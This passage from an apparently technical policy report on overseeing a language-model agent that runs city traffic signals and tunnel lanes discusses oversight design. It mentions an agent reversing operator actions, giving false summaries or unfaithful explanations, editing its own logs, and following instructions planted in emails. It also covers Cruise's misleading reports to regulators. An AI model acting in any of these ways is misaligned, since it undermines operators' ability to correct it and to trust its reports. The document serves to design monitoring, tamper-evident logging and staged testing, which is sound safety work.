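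Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the corrected version would have kept the car stationary. Insurance Journal (2023) reports the company's estimate that, without the fix, a similar crash might have put someone at risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars had driven 100 miles a day, that would have meant one such crash every three and a half months to three years.

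The pullover depended on knowing where the pedestrian was and where the lane ended, just when the car's information was at its worst. A fallback should need less information than the behaviour it replaces. In the city's tunnel, a fallback that reopened lanes to clear the traffic would depend on knowing that they were empty, while one that kept closed lanes closed would not.

#### What Cruise told regulators

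More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to an investigation Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Staff planned to play a full video and rely on it to show what had happened. They did not mention the dragging aloud, and in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise did discuss the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies.

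The accounts of the DMV meeting conflict. The California DMV says that the video it saw ended at the car's first stop, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. The DMV received the full footage on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video Cruise had played. Cars with the same fallback stayed on the road for three weeks, until the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

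The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, did receive the full video on 3 October. But according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise's written reports of 3 and 11 October left out the dragging, and the company first reported it in writing on 3 November. Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty. It also paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities regulator, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

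Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. That finding now carries less weight because Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

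### When a whole fleet stops at once

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars stopped, and some passengers reportedly stayed inside for nearly two hours. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that the doors opened, but people hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. Some of the cars were on overpasses and elevated roads (Gioino, 2026). Police reported no injuries.

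The police blamed the Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan on a "system failure" without saying what had failed. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that a message inside one car mentioned a "network issue" and that a professor at Tongji University suspected a breakdown in communication. 凤凰网's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and that their minimal-risk strategy then stopped them where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions. Baidu had still not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A lost link is the most likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed.

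Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the day after the traffic jam and restarted it only in August, in outlying districts. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that China also stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars. By late July the authorities were allowing them again, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026).

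If the cars did lose their link, stopping may have been defensible for each car individually, but a hundred stopped cars block main roads, including those that recovery crews need. According to FintecDaily, a message on one passenger's screen said help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten.

Averages can hide this risk. Suppose 1,000 cars run around the clock, and each loses its link at random nine times a year for ten minutes. Each car is out of action for 90 minutes a year, and staff will rarely see two stopped at once. Suppose instead that a central server fails once a year for 90 minutes. The average per car is the same, but all 1,000 stop together. If staff have to collect the cars, 20 crews who each recover two an hour will need 25 hours.

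A fleet's fallback should therefore not depend on anything the vehicles share. For example, a draft Chinese standard would require a self-driving system to rely on its own local equipment when communication becomes unstable or remote help fails, according to 凤凰网. Operators can also install software updates on a tenth of the fleet at a time, so that a faulty update can't stop every car.

The city's 40 junctions have the same weakness if one language model on a supplier's server controls them all. The fixed-time plan stored in each roadside cabinet is a good fallback because it needs no network, but plans at neighbouring junctions have to stay in step. If a cabinet's clock drifts by two seconds a day, it will be a minute out after a month, and traffic released by one junction will meet a red light at the next, so each cabinet needs its own accurate time source.

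The return to normal needs planning too. If all 40 junctions went back to the agent at once, they could change plans together and disrupt traffic again, so staff should reconnect a few at a time.

### Handing over to a person

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but one pilot had pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

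The autopilot disconnected because its data was bad, and the pilots had to take over with the same data. The city's operators could face the same problem. If the agent fails because the road detectors have stopped working, the operator who takes over won't have their data either.

Cruise's handover failed even though remote staff saw the collision almost immediately. The company first classed it as minor, partly because of how those staff had described it. A bystander called the emergency services, and nothing in the investigation indicates that anyone at Cruise did. The company had a written procedure for serious incidents, but one employee said staff abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". Koopman recommends scripting handovers to specify what information people must pass on, and practising them regularly.

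A short procedure for the traffic centre might look like this:

1. The equipment enters its fallback before anyone responds, so the operator doesn't have to rush.
2. An alarm goes to one named operator. If that person doesn't accept within a minute, it goes to a deputy on duty.
3. The operator's screen shows live camera pictures and the actual state of every signal, sign and lane. It then lists what has failed, which of the agent's commands are still in force and which requests are waiting. All of this comes from the equipment and its logs, because a failing agent may give a false summary.
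4. When the operator accepts, the control system blocks the agent's accounts. Otherwise the agent could recover and reverse what the operator has just done.
5. The agent regains its authority only when the operator restores it, one type of command at a time, after staff have found out why it failed.

The fallback has to stay safe for as long as the slowest realistic handover takes. If an operator might be on the phone for 10 minutes and then need five more to understand the situation, the fallback must work unattended for at least 15 minutes. A fixed signal plan can easily do that, but a tunnel with no working way to detect stopped cars can't safely be left unattended for that long.

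Operators also need to keep the skills they rarely use once the agent is running. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away routine practice and leaves people with the rare, difficult cases. An operator who hasn't retimed a junction for a year will be slow when the agent fails. If 12 operators each took a two-hour turn running the signals by hand every month, the agent would be out of use only about 3% of the time. Some of this practice should use a simulator with detectors missing and a crash in the tunnel, since running the signals on quiet afternoons won't prepare anyone for a real failure. The city should time these exercises, because slower responses would show that skills are fading.

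### Fallbacks for the traffic centre

A missing reviewer is the easiest failure to overlook, because the equipment still works. If the operator collapses, every command that goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it will still go through. Trains have long used devices that apply the brakes if the driver stops responding. The traffic centre could similarly ask the operator to press a button every ten minutes and treat a missed prompt as a failure.

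The times in the table are invented, and the city would have to set its own.

| What fails | How the system notices | Signals | Ring-road speed limits | Tunnel lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | No status message for 15 seconds, or a sudden rise in blocked commands | Finish the current phase safely, then run the fixed-time plan | Keep the current limit; the limiter lowers it if fog thickens | Closed lanes stay closed; a separate detector alerts the operator to stopped cars |
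| Sensor data | Readings over 60 seconds old, or sensors that disagree | Fixed-time plan at the affected junctions | Use the poor-visibility limit if the fog sensors fail | The operator watches the cameras; if they fail too, staff close the tunnel to new traffic |
| Network | Equipment receives no valid message for 30 seconds | Each cabinet runs its stored plan from its own clock | Keep the current limit for ten minutes, then use the poor-visibility limit | Closed lanes stay closed; local equipment closes a lane if it detects a stopped car; staff go to the tunnel |
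| Reviewer | The operator misses a prompt and doesn't respond within a minute | Fixed-time plan until a deputy takes over | The agent may lower limits but not raise them | The agent may close lanes, subject to the limiter; reopening waits for the deputy |

A storm could cause several of these failures in the same hour. If two rows specify different actions, the equipment should take the more restrictive one, so a lane stays closed if either row would keep it closed. Closing the whole tunnel also diverts its traffic onto streets whose signals may already be running on fixed plans. Engineers should therefore store a second fixed plan in every cabinet, with timings for a closed tunnel, and give staff a way to select it there when the network is down.

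## Testing, recording and auditing before authority is widened

The city has designed a limiter, checkpoints and fallbacks but has not yet seen any of them work with the agent it bought. It can test them in stages, starting where a wrong command can't hurt anyone. Each type of command should go through the stages separately, so the agent may be adjusting green times by itself while its commands to close tunnels are still only logged, not carried out.

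### Five stages of testing

In the first stage, replay, staff feed the agent a year of stored detector readings, camera pictures and police messages, then compare its proposals with what the operators did and what the hazard analysis requires. This is an easy way to find misread messages, wrong lane numbers and slow answers. Staff can also run one incident 20 times to see whether the commands vary, or plant an instruction in an old email to see whether the agent follows it.

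Replaying stored data can't show how traffic would have responded to the agent's commands. If the agent closes a lane at 08:03 and the operator on the day closed it at 08:05, the data recorded after 08:03 doesn't show the traffic that the earlier closure would have produced. Good scores on fixed data can also mislead. Sabir and colleagues give the example of TransitGPT, which analyses public transport timetables. Letting it retry failed code raised its accuracy from 74% to 90% with one language model and from 84% to 93% with another, but these scores don't measure whether buses would run better.

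The agent can move to the next stage when, on months of data not used to tune it, it proposes every command that the hazard constraints require and none that breaks them.

In simulation, the traffic reacts to the agent, and staff can stage events the city has never had, such as a tunnel fire during a power cut. Sabir and colleagues propose testing four versions under the same conditions: the conventional specialist system alone, the language model alone, the language model directing the specialist system, and that combination with its independent monitor, fallback and any human approval. Without the first version, a supplier could credit the language model with gains that come from the specialist system. The city should also use simulation to run the agent with the limiter disconnected, which would be too dangerous on a real road, and count the dangerous commands it proposes.

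Simulated drivers do only what programmers told them to, so if none ever ignores a red cross, lane closures will look safer than they are. Staff should check that the simulator reproduces the queues recorded on days that nobody used to set it up. The agent is ready for live data when the full version beats the specialist system alone, the limiter stops every dangerous command on the city's list, and each fallback starts when staff deliberately cause the failure it is meant for.

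The third stage is shadow operation, in which the agent works on live data and the city records its commands without carrying them out. The agent has to cope for the first time with frozen detectors and with 30 messages arriving in the same minute. Its accounts should not yet have permission to send commands, because someone could accidentally switch off a "do not execute" setting. Operators shouldn't see its proposals either, because they may start to follow them and spoil the comparison between its decisions and theirs.

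When the agent and the operator disagree, reviewers who don't know which proposal came from whom should judge the case, because the operator isn't always right. Like replay, shadow operation can't show what the agent's commands would have done, because the operators' commands shape the traffic. This stage should last long enough to include bad weather and several serious incidents. It ends when reviewers have found no dangerous proposals and the agent has met its deadlines in the busiest hours.

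The city then lets the agent carry out a few commands under supervision. An operator might approve each signal plan the agent chooses at five junctions, which would show for the first time how its commands affect real traffic. To compare the agent fairly with the usual controller, staff could choose at random each morning which one runs the junctions. Quiet days would then be less likely to favour one of them, as quiet weeks may have done in the Traffic-R1 pilot.

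Operators are probably more alert during a trial than they will be a year later, so supervised action can't show how the agent performs when nobody is paying attention. Supervised action also doesn't suit tunnel lane closures, which leave no time for approval. Staff could test the agent's response at night, when the tunnel is closed for maintenance, by parking an empty car in one lane.

The city should decide in advance how long the trial will last and which results would count as failure. Otherwise it may expand the agent's use too soon, with no agreed standard to judge it by, as the FAA appears to have done with SMART.

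In the last stage, once the supervised trial has met its targets, the agent acts routinely within the envelope. The city should then widen the envelope in one respect at a time, for example from five junctions to ten, and never in the same week as a software update. Otherwise, staff won't know which change caused a problem. Even years of good results at this stage are weak evidence of how the agent would perform in conditions outside the envelope.

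#### When to move back

The city also needs to agree on what would reduce the agent's authority. The table gives some possible triggers.

| What happens | What the city does |
|---|---|
| A dangerous command reaches the equipment, even if it hurts nobody | Returns that command to shadow operation until staff know the cause |
| The supplier changes the model, its instructions or its tools | Repeats replay and simulation, then a short period of shadow operation |
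| The limiter blocks twice as many commands as usual for a week | Requires approval for each command, or withdraws it if there is no time for approval |
| Operators miss too many planted errors in practice sessions | Stops the agent from issuing commands that rely on their review |
| Part of the record is missing | Suspends the agent's authority until the recorder works |
| Engineers change the road layout or the sensors | Repeats simulation and shadow operation for the affected sites |

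Someone outside the project should have the power to order these moves, because a team that has spent two years on an agent will be tempted to wait for more data.

### How far published systems have got

Most published systems have not gone beyond the second stage. Sabir and colleagues grade their 42 families of studies on two scales, one for what the system did and one for where researchers tested it. Both scales are separate from the A0 to A3 scale of authority.

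| Grade | Meaning | Families |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Describes, predicts or answers questions, but takes no part in a decision to act | 12 |
| C1 | Gives advice that someone or something else carries out | 8 |
| C2 | Carries out a limited action | 8 |
| C3 | Acts, receives the result and changes a later decision because of it | 14 |
| E0 | No test on the task | 0 |
| E1 | Test on fixed or historical data | 21 |
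| E2 | Test in a simulation that responds to the system | 20 |
| E3 | Controlled test in a real setting | 1 |
| E4 | Sustained routine operation | 0 |

Replay counts as E1, even when it uses real data. Shadow operation can qualify as E3 if researchers systematically record the system's outputs alongside what happened on the road. A short pilot is also E3. To reach E4, a system needs long-term results, continuous monitoring and evidence of how its operators dealt with incidents.

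Only one of the 14 families at C3 had been tested outside simulation. It was a car in which a language model periodically turned sensor data into broad instructions for a conventional controller. None had been tested outside simulation in a control room, including the two that controlled traffic signals.

None of the 42 families provided substantive evidence on robustness and failure. Researchers had tested 28 of them under some difficult conditions, and the evidence for the other 14 was inadequate. This is probably the most worrying result in the review for someone deciding on a deployment, because robustness is what the city most needs to know about before a storm.

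Sabir and colleagues acknowledge limits in their review's method. One reviewer checked each family, and the team used AI to help with searching and drafting. When they repeated the grading with the earlier grades hidden, the capability grade was the same for 40 families and the validation grade for 37. This shows consistency within one team, but another team might grade differently. They gave doubtful cases the lower grade. They also relied on public reports in English, so they may have missed private tests by companies.

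A second review, *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations*, used different rules and reached a similar conclusion. Of the 127 reports it covers, 97 describe a measured offline or simulated test, one describes a live pilot (Traffic-R1), and none describes sustained routine operation. Sabir and colleagues also found no sustained routine operation, but they place no signal-control system at E3, so the number of real-world tests depends partly on what each review includes.

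### What a clean trial proves

Suppose the agent completes a trial without a single harmful command. If each command has a probability p of being harmful, and the commands are independent, the chance that all n commands in the trial are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence, set this chance to one in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

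When p is small, the left side is very close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

A 90-day trial at 500 commands a day gives 45,000 commands. If none is harmful, the city can conclude with 95% confidence, by the statistical rule of three, that fewer than one command in 15,000 is harmful. An agent at that limit would still issue a harmful command every 30 days on average.

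To show that fewer than one command in a million is harmful, the city would need about 3 million clean commands, or more than 16 years at 500 a day. One harmful command along the way would raise that to about 4.7 million commands, or 26 years. The target isn't excessive, because a rate of one in a million means a harmful command about every five and a half years in one city, but every 20 days across 100 cities using the same agent.

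In practice, the risk is higher than the formula implies. If staff notice only half of the harmful commands, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. If the supplier updates the model every three months, the count restarts each time and the city never gets past 45,000. The commands also aren't independent. Thousands of small changes on dry weekday mornings are nearly the same test repeated, and they provide little evidence of how the agent would behave in a flood.

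Simulation can test an agent on many commands quickly. With 100 copies running at once and nine seconds per answer, 3 million commands take about three days. But the results apply to the real road only as far as the simulator resembles it.

#### What the limiter adds

With a limiter, the city has two smaller claims to prove, one about the agent and one about the limiter. If the agent makes 3,000 proposals over six days and none is dangerous, its rate of dangerous proposals is below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If engineers also send the limiter 3,000 dangerous commands on a test rig and it blocks them all, it misses fewer than one in 1,000, again with 95% confidence. Multiplying the two bounds gives less than one dangerous command reaching the equipment per million proposals, with at least 90% confidence.

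This calculation assumes that the agent's real mistakes are no harder to catch than the test commands. That may be false, because the agent and the limiter could both overlook the same hazard, such as fuel leaking from a lorry. The test commands should therefore include every dangerous proposal from simulation and shadow operation, as well as some commands written by people whose job is to get past the limiter. The six days should also be spread over different seasons and kinds of incident.

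#### Building a safety case

No single test can show that a system is safe enough, so engineers in railways, aviation and other industries often write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. It breaks that main claim into smaller claims that someone can check.

For tunnel closures, the main claim might be that giving the agent this command does not make drivers more likely to meet a stopped car in an open lane. It would rest on claims such as these:

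- The limiter rejects any closure that would send traffic towards a stopped vehicle. The evidence is a check of its logic against every combination of inputs.
- The radar detects stopped vehicles. The evidence is a series of tests with parked cars and motorcycles, including in smoke.
- If the agent fails to act, a separate alarm reaches the operator in time. The evidence is a set of timed exercises on busy shifts.

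Each claim should also come with a description of what would prove it wrong. If the radar misses a motorcycle during operation, staff can see at once which part of the argument has failed and which commands depend on it.

A safety case can also be completed as paperwork without identifying serious hazards. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but in a later review Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, and had missed the fire hazard. The city should give its safety case to a reviewer who gains nothing from approving it and whose task is to find the weakest claim.

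Sabir and colleagues list several standards that could help with this work, including ISO 26262 for electronic faults in road vehicles and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. They warn that these standards alone do not validate an agent.

### What to record for each command

The city needs a record that lets an investigator reconstruct what happened before it can use any of this evidence. The table shows an invented entry for a car stopped in lane 1 of the tunnel at 08:03:10.

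| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with the times of measurement and arrival | Radar: stopped vehicle in lane 1, measured 08:03:11, received 08:03:12. Police message: "car stopped in lane 2", received 08:03:14 |
| Versions | Model 4.2, instructions dated 3 March, tunnel tool 1.9, limiter rules 12 |
| Proposed command | Close lane 2, proposed 08:03:23 |
| Limiter's verdict | Rejected 08:03:23 because lane 1 contains a stopped vehicle |
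| Reviewer's action | Operator alerted 08:03:24; operator closed lane 1 at 08:03:29 |
| Outcome, measured independently | Lamp current confirms a red cross over lane 1 at 08:03:30; radar shows no vehicle entering lane 1 after 08:03:33 |

An investigator could quickly work out from this entry that the police and the tunnel system number the lanes from opposite sides, and that the agent followed the police message rather than the radar. Without the inputs, the entry would show only that the agent chose the wrong lane. Each input needs two times because a reading can arrive promptly and still be old. The outcome has to come from the lamp and the radar, since the agent may report a closure as successful just because it sent the command.

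The city's recorder should store the agent's inputs as well as its commands, even when the agent does nothing, because the hazard analysis also includes commands that the agent fails to give. Staff can then compare a separate detector's list of stopped cars with the list of closures and investigate every car without a matching closure.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the US regulator NHTSA asked Waymo for a similar list of details about each incident in which a robotaxi had passed a stopped school bus. These included the software version in enough detail to identify updates, the time and coordinates, the moment the car asked for remote help, and video from at least 30 seconds before the violation until 30 seconds after it. NHTSA also asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus, because the number of violations is hard to interpret without the number of encounters.

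#### Why the agent's explanation is not enough

A language model can explain any command it has issued, but it generates the explanation by the same process as the command, and the explanation may be plausible without giving the real cause. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

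Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish stories that merely rationalise an outcome from explanations that people can test. The city can use its records to test the agent's explanations. If the agent's stated reason for closing a lane is a police message, staff can replay the incident 20 times without that message. If the agent still closes the lane in 19 of the replays, the message was probably not the reason. NHTSA asked Waymo for brief explanations of its cars' decisions, but it also required video synchronised with the cars' planned paths and their predictions of others' movements.

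#### Protecting the log

If the agent can edit its log, nobody can rely on the log after an accident. An agent told to free up disk space might delete last month's records without any intent to deceive, and an attacker who takes over the agent would want to remove the evidence.

A separate recorder should therefore copy the messages that pass between the agent, the limiter and the equipment. The agent should have no account on this recorder. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend logs that reveal tampering. One common method gives each entry a number and a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry changes its code and every code after it. If the recorder sends the latest code to an outside auditor each night, the auditor can detect later changes to the entries it covers, even those made by the city's own administrators. The method can't detect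 an entry that was false when first stored, which is another reason to take measurements from independent sensors.

An auditor with direct access also doesn't have to rely on what an operator chooses to report. Regulators had to rely on Cruise's written reports, which left out that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

The auditor should read every blocked command and a random sample of the unblocked ones. If 1% of unblocked commands are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. These probabilities don't apply to a sample chosen by the supplier.

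### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's robotaxis already act routinely within set limits, so their trouble with school buses shows what monitoring after release has to catch. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus and past students who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened a federal investigation on 17 October, based on a single media report. NHTSA noted that Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July and was adding about two million a week, and judged that similar earlier incidents were likely.

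Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December. Its cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This feature had not caused the problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what others will do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on.

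An update to one function broke another that engineers had not meant to change. The 100 million miles were all logged with earlier versions, so they provided no evidence about this fault. The city should therefore repeat replay and simulation tests after every update, even if the supplier calls it minor.

Waymo's own monitoring partly worked. It detected the first known case on 22 September, and in October engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and its recall covered 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

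Others counted more incidents. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, cites 19 documented by the Austin school district alone. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025). The article also reports that five of the incidents happened in November, after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo installed the update gradually, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

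The difference between 12 and 19 is unsurprising, because a citation requires someone to report the violation and an official to act on it. NTSB investigators note that the Austin bus a Waymo car passed on 12 January 2026 had cameras that film vehicles failing to stop. Such cameras give a school district a record that doesn't depend on Waymo. The city's equivalent would be to count wrong lane closures using the tunnel radar instead of complaints.

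#### Did the fix work?

Violations continued after the fix. The Austin district reported the January incident, in which a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer, and another two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB is investigating both.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a further investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

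Most of the incidents came after the fix, which shows that the problem didn't end, but not that the fix did nothing. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period after it could include most of a school year. If the fix cut the rate of violations to a third, two months at the old rate and nine at the new one would still put 60% of the incidents after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is hidden from the public, so outsiders can't work out the actual rate.

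Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and some incidents in 2025 did not lead to citations.

Koopman asks how anyone can be confident when a company says a fault is fixed, and counts two failed fixes in the case he discusses in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The rule of three gives part of an answer. If cars wrongly passed one in every 200 stopped buses before a fix, they would need 600 clean encounters in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Waymo's fleet might reach that number quickly, but nobody can check without knowing how many encounters there were.

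The count should also cover every illegally passed bus, whatever the cause. The January incident involved a wrong answer from a person, which new driving software might not prevent. If Waymo counted only incidents caused by the fault it had repaired, it could report complete success while its cars were still passing buses illegally.

Waymo had kept its cars on the road at school times and relied on the fix for the school bus problem, but it responded differently to a later problem with closed freeway lanes. In November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and the company then halted freeway driving across the US, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. An NHTSA recall notice confirms that Waymo restricted freeway driving while still developing a remedy.

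## Meeting the rules on automated authority in each mode of transport

Most rules on automated transport apply to something an inspector can examine before it enters service, such as a car, a ship or a signalling component. California could order Waymo's cars off its freeways because the state issues their permits, but no regulator issues a comparable permit for software that retimes a city's traffic lights. The table gives the main regimes as of December 2026.

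| Regime | What it covers | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI safety components in road-traffic management, among many other uses | Yes, but these duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| EASA's AI specifications | AI in European aviation | Not yet; they are a proposal |
| FAA's AI roadmap | AI in US aviation | No |
| UN Regulation on automated driving | Driving systems of cars, buses and lorries | Not yet; governments can object until late January 2027 |
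| EU type-approval rules | Driving systems of fully automated vehicles | Yes |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles and the companies behind them | It is law, but the full scheme is not yet running |
| US federal rules | Vehicles, mostly after they go on sale | Recalls and crash reporting do; guidance on automated driving does not |
| California's permits | Driverless vehicles on the state's roads | Yes |
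| Rail safety standards | Signalling, train control and changes to them | Yes, mostly through the approval process |
| IMO's code for autonomous ships | Cargo ships | No; it has been in effect as a voluntary code since 1 July 2026 |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, which is listed in Annex III. Under the 2024 text, a component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property.

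If the invented city were in the EU, its agent would almost certainly be high-risk, because closing tunnel lanes around stopped cars is a safety function in any ordinary sense. An agent that only chose between approved signal plans would be harder to classify. Its supplier could argue that the roadside cabinets prevent conflicting green lights whatever the agent does, so a malfunction would cause only delay. But according to the hazard analysis, a bad plan at 400 junctions could hold up ambulances and tempt drivers to run red lights. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on classifying such systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and they may settle some of these cases.

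The classification depends on the purpose the supplier intended. If the city buys an agent for retiming signals and then connects it to the tunnel, the city has changed that purpose. The Act then treats the city as the provider, whose duties are much heavier than a user's.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. Providers and users must keep these logs for at least six months. The article doesn't explicitly require logs to include a limiter's decision or an independent measurement of the outcome, so a log could comply and still not show an investigator which lane actually closed.

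Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias. Oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a person need not approve every command. Having an operator supervise 470 small signal changes a day could therefore satisfy the article. A stop button would probably comply if it left junctions on their fixed plans, but would not if it also cancelled every lane closure.

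The provider of this class of system assesses its own compliance and no outside body checks it first, so a city that wants an independent opinion has to pay for one.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Some agents may have longer, because the 2024 text exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

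#### Vehicles, trains, aircraft and ships

The Act handles most vehicles through their own laws. Cars, trains, marine equipment and civil aviation are in Section B of Annex I, and for these the Act mainly obliges the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes each sector's rules. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 August 2028 as the date when the high-risk duties reach products covered by the laws in Annex I, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* ties that date to Section A, which covers products such as lifts and medical devices.

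A rail supplier preparing for August 2028 may therefore have the wrong date, because the requirements will apply to its trains only once they are written into railway law.

### Aviation

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, sorts AI by its relationship with the person using it. Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. Level 1 AI assists a person, who still decides. Level 2 AI takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 AI may operate with little or no real-time human involvement.

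SMART would be at Level 1. If EASA's scale applied to roads, the city's signal commands would be at Level 2 while an operator watched them, but closer to Level 3 at four in the morning with the operator on the phone, even with the same software. The city should therefore judge the level by how its operators actually work, not by the design documents.

EASA's current rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2, based on the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each field of aviation. EASA lists the air traffic management regulation among those to be amended, so the same framework could cover software in both aircraft and control centres. EASA has so far explored Level 3 only in a draft concept paper, which includes operations in which the user is absent.

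In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. It also asks engineers to treat AI as a tool and keep responsibility with people. Binding rules that predate the roadmap still apply. The pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft, and an airliner's manufacturer must show that any failure that could cause a crash is extremely improbable.

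Those rules barely cover a planning tool on the ground. The FAA both runs and regulates US air traffic control. A separate office inside the agency oversees the controllers, but SMART has no regulator outside the FAA, which is a good reason for the audit that House Democrats requested.

### Automated road vehicles

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved two regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called them the first global regulations for such systems. One, a UN Regulation, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other, a global technical regulation similar in substance, also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

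After the vote on the UN Regulation, a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave governments six months to object. The Regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to session records on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* states that manufacturers must also fit a data recorder, report serious occurrences and show that their simulations are credible.

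Reviewing a company's written case for approval suits software better than a fixed test does, since a car that passes a test may behave differently after a software update. It also demands more of regulators, who need the skill to find weak claims in a long document written by the applicant.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party wants to give the group drafting the rules three more years for further items, and in October the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan show why such a plan matters. A fleet could block a city even if each of its cars met every requirement for a single vehicle.

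The European Union already has binding type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, under which manufacturers have to report data from vehicles in use.

#### The UK

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles in Great Britain to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. It makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, answerable for how each vehicle drives. If nobody on board is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act leaves much of the detail on remote oversight to later regulations, and the government has been aiming to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

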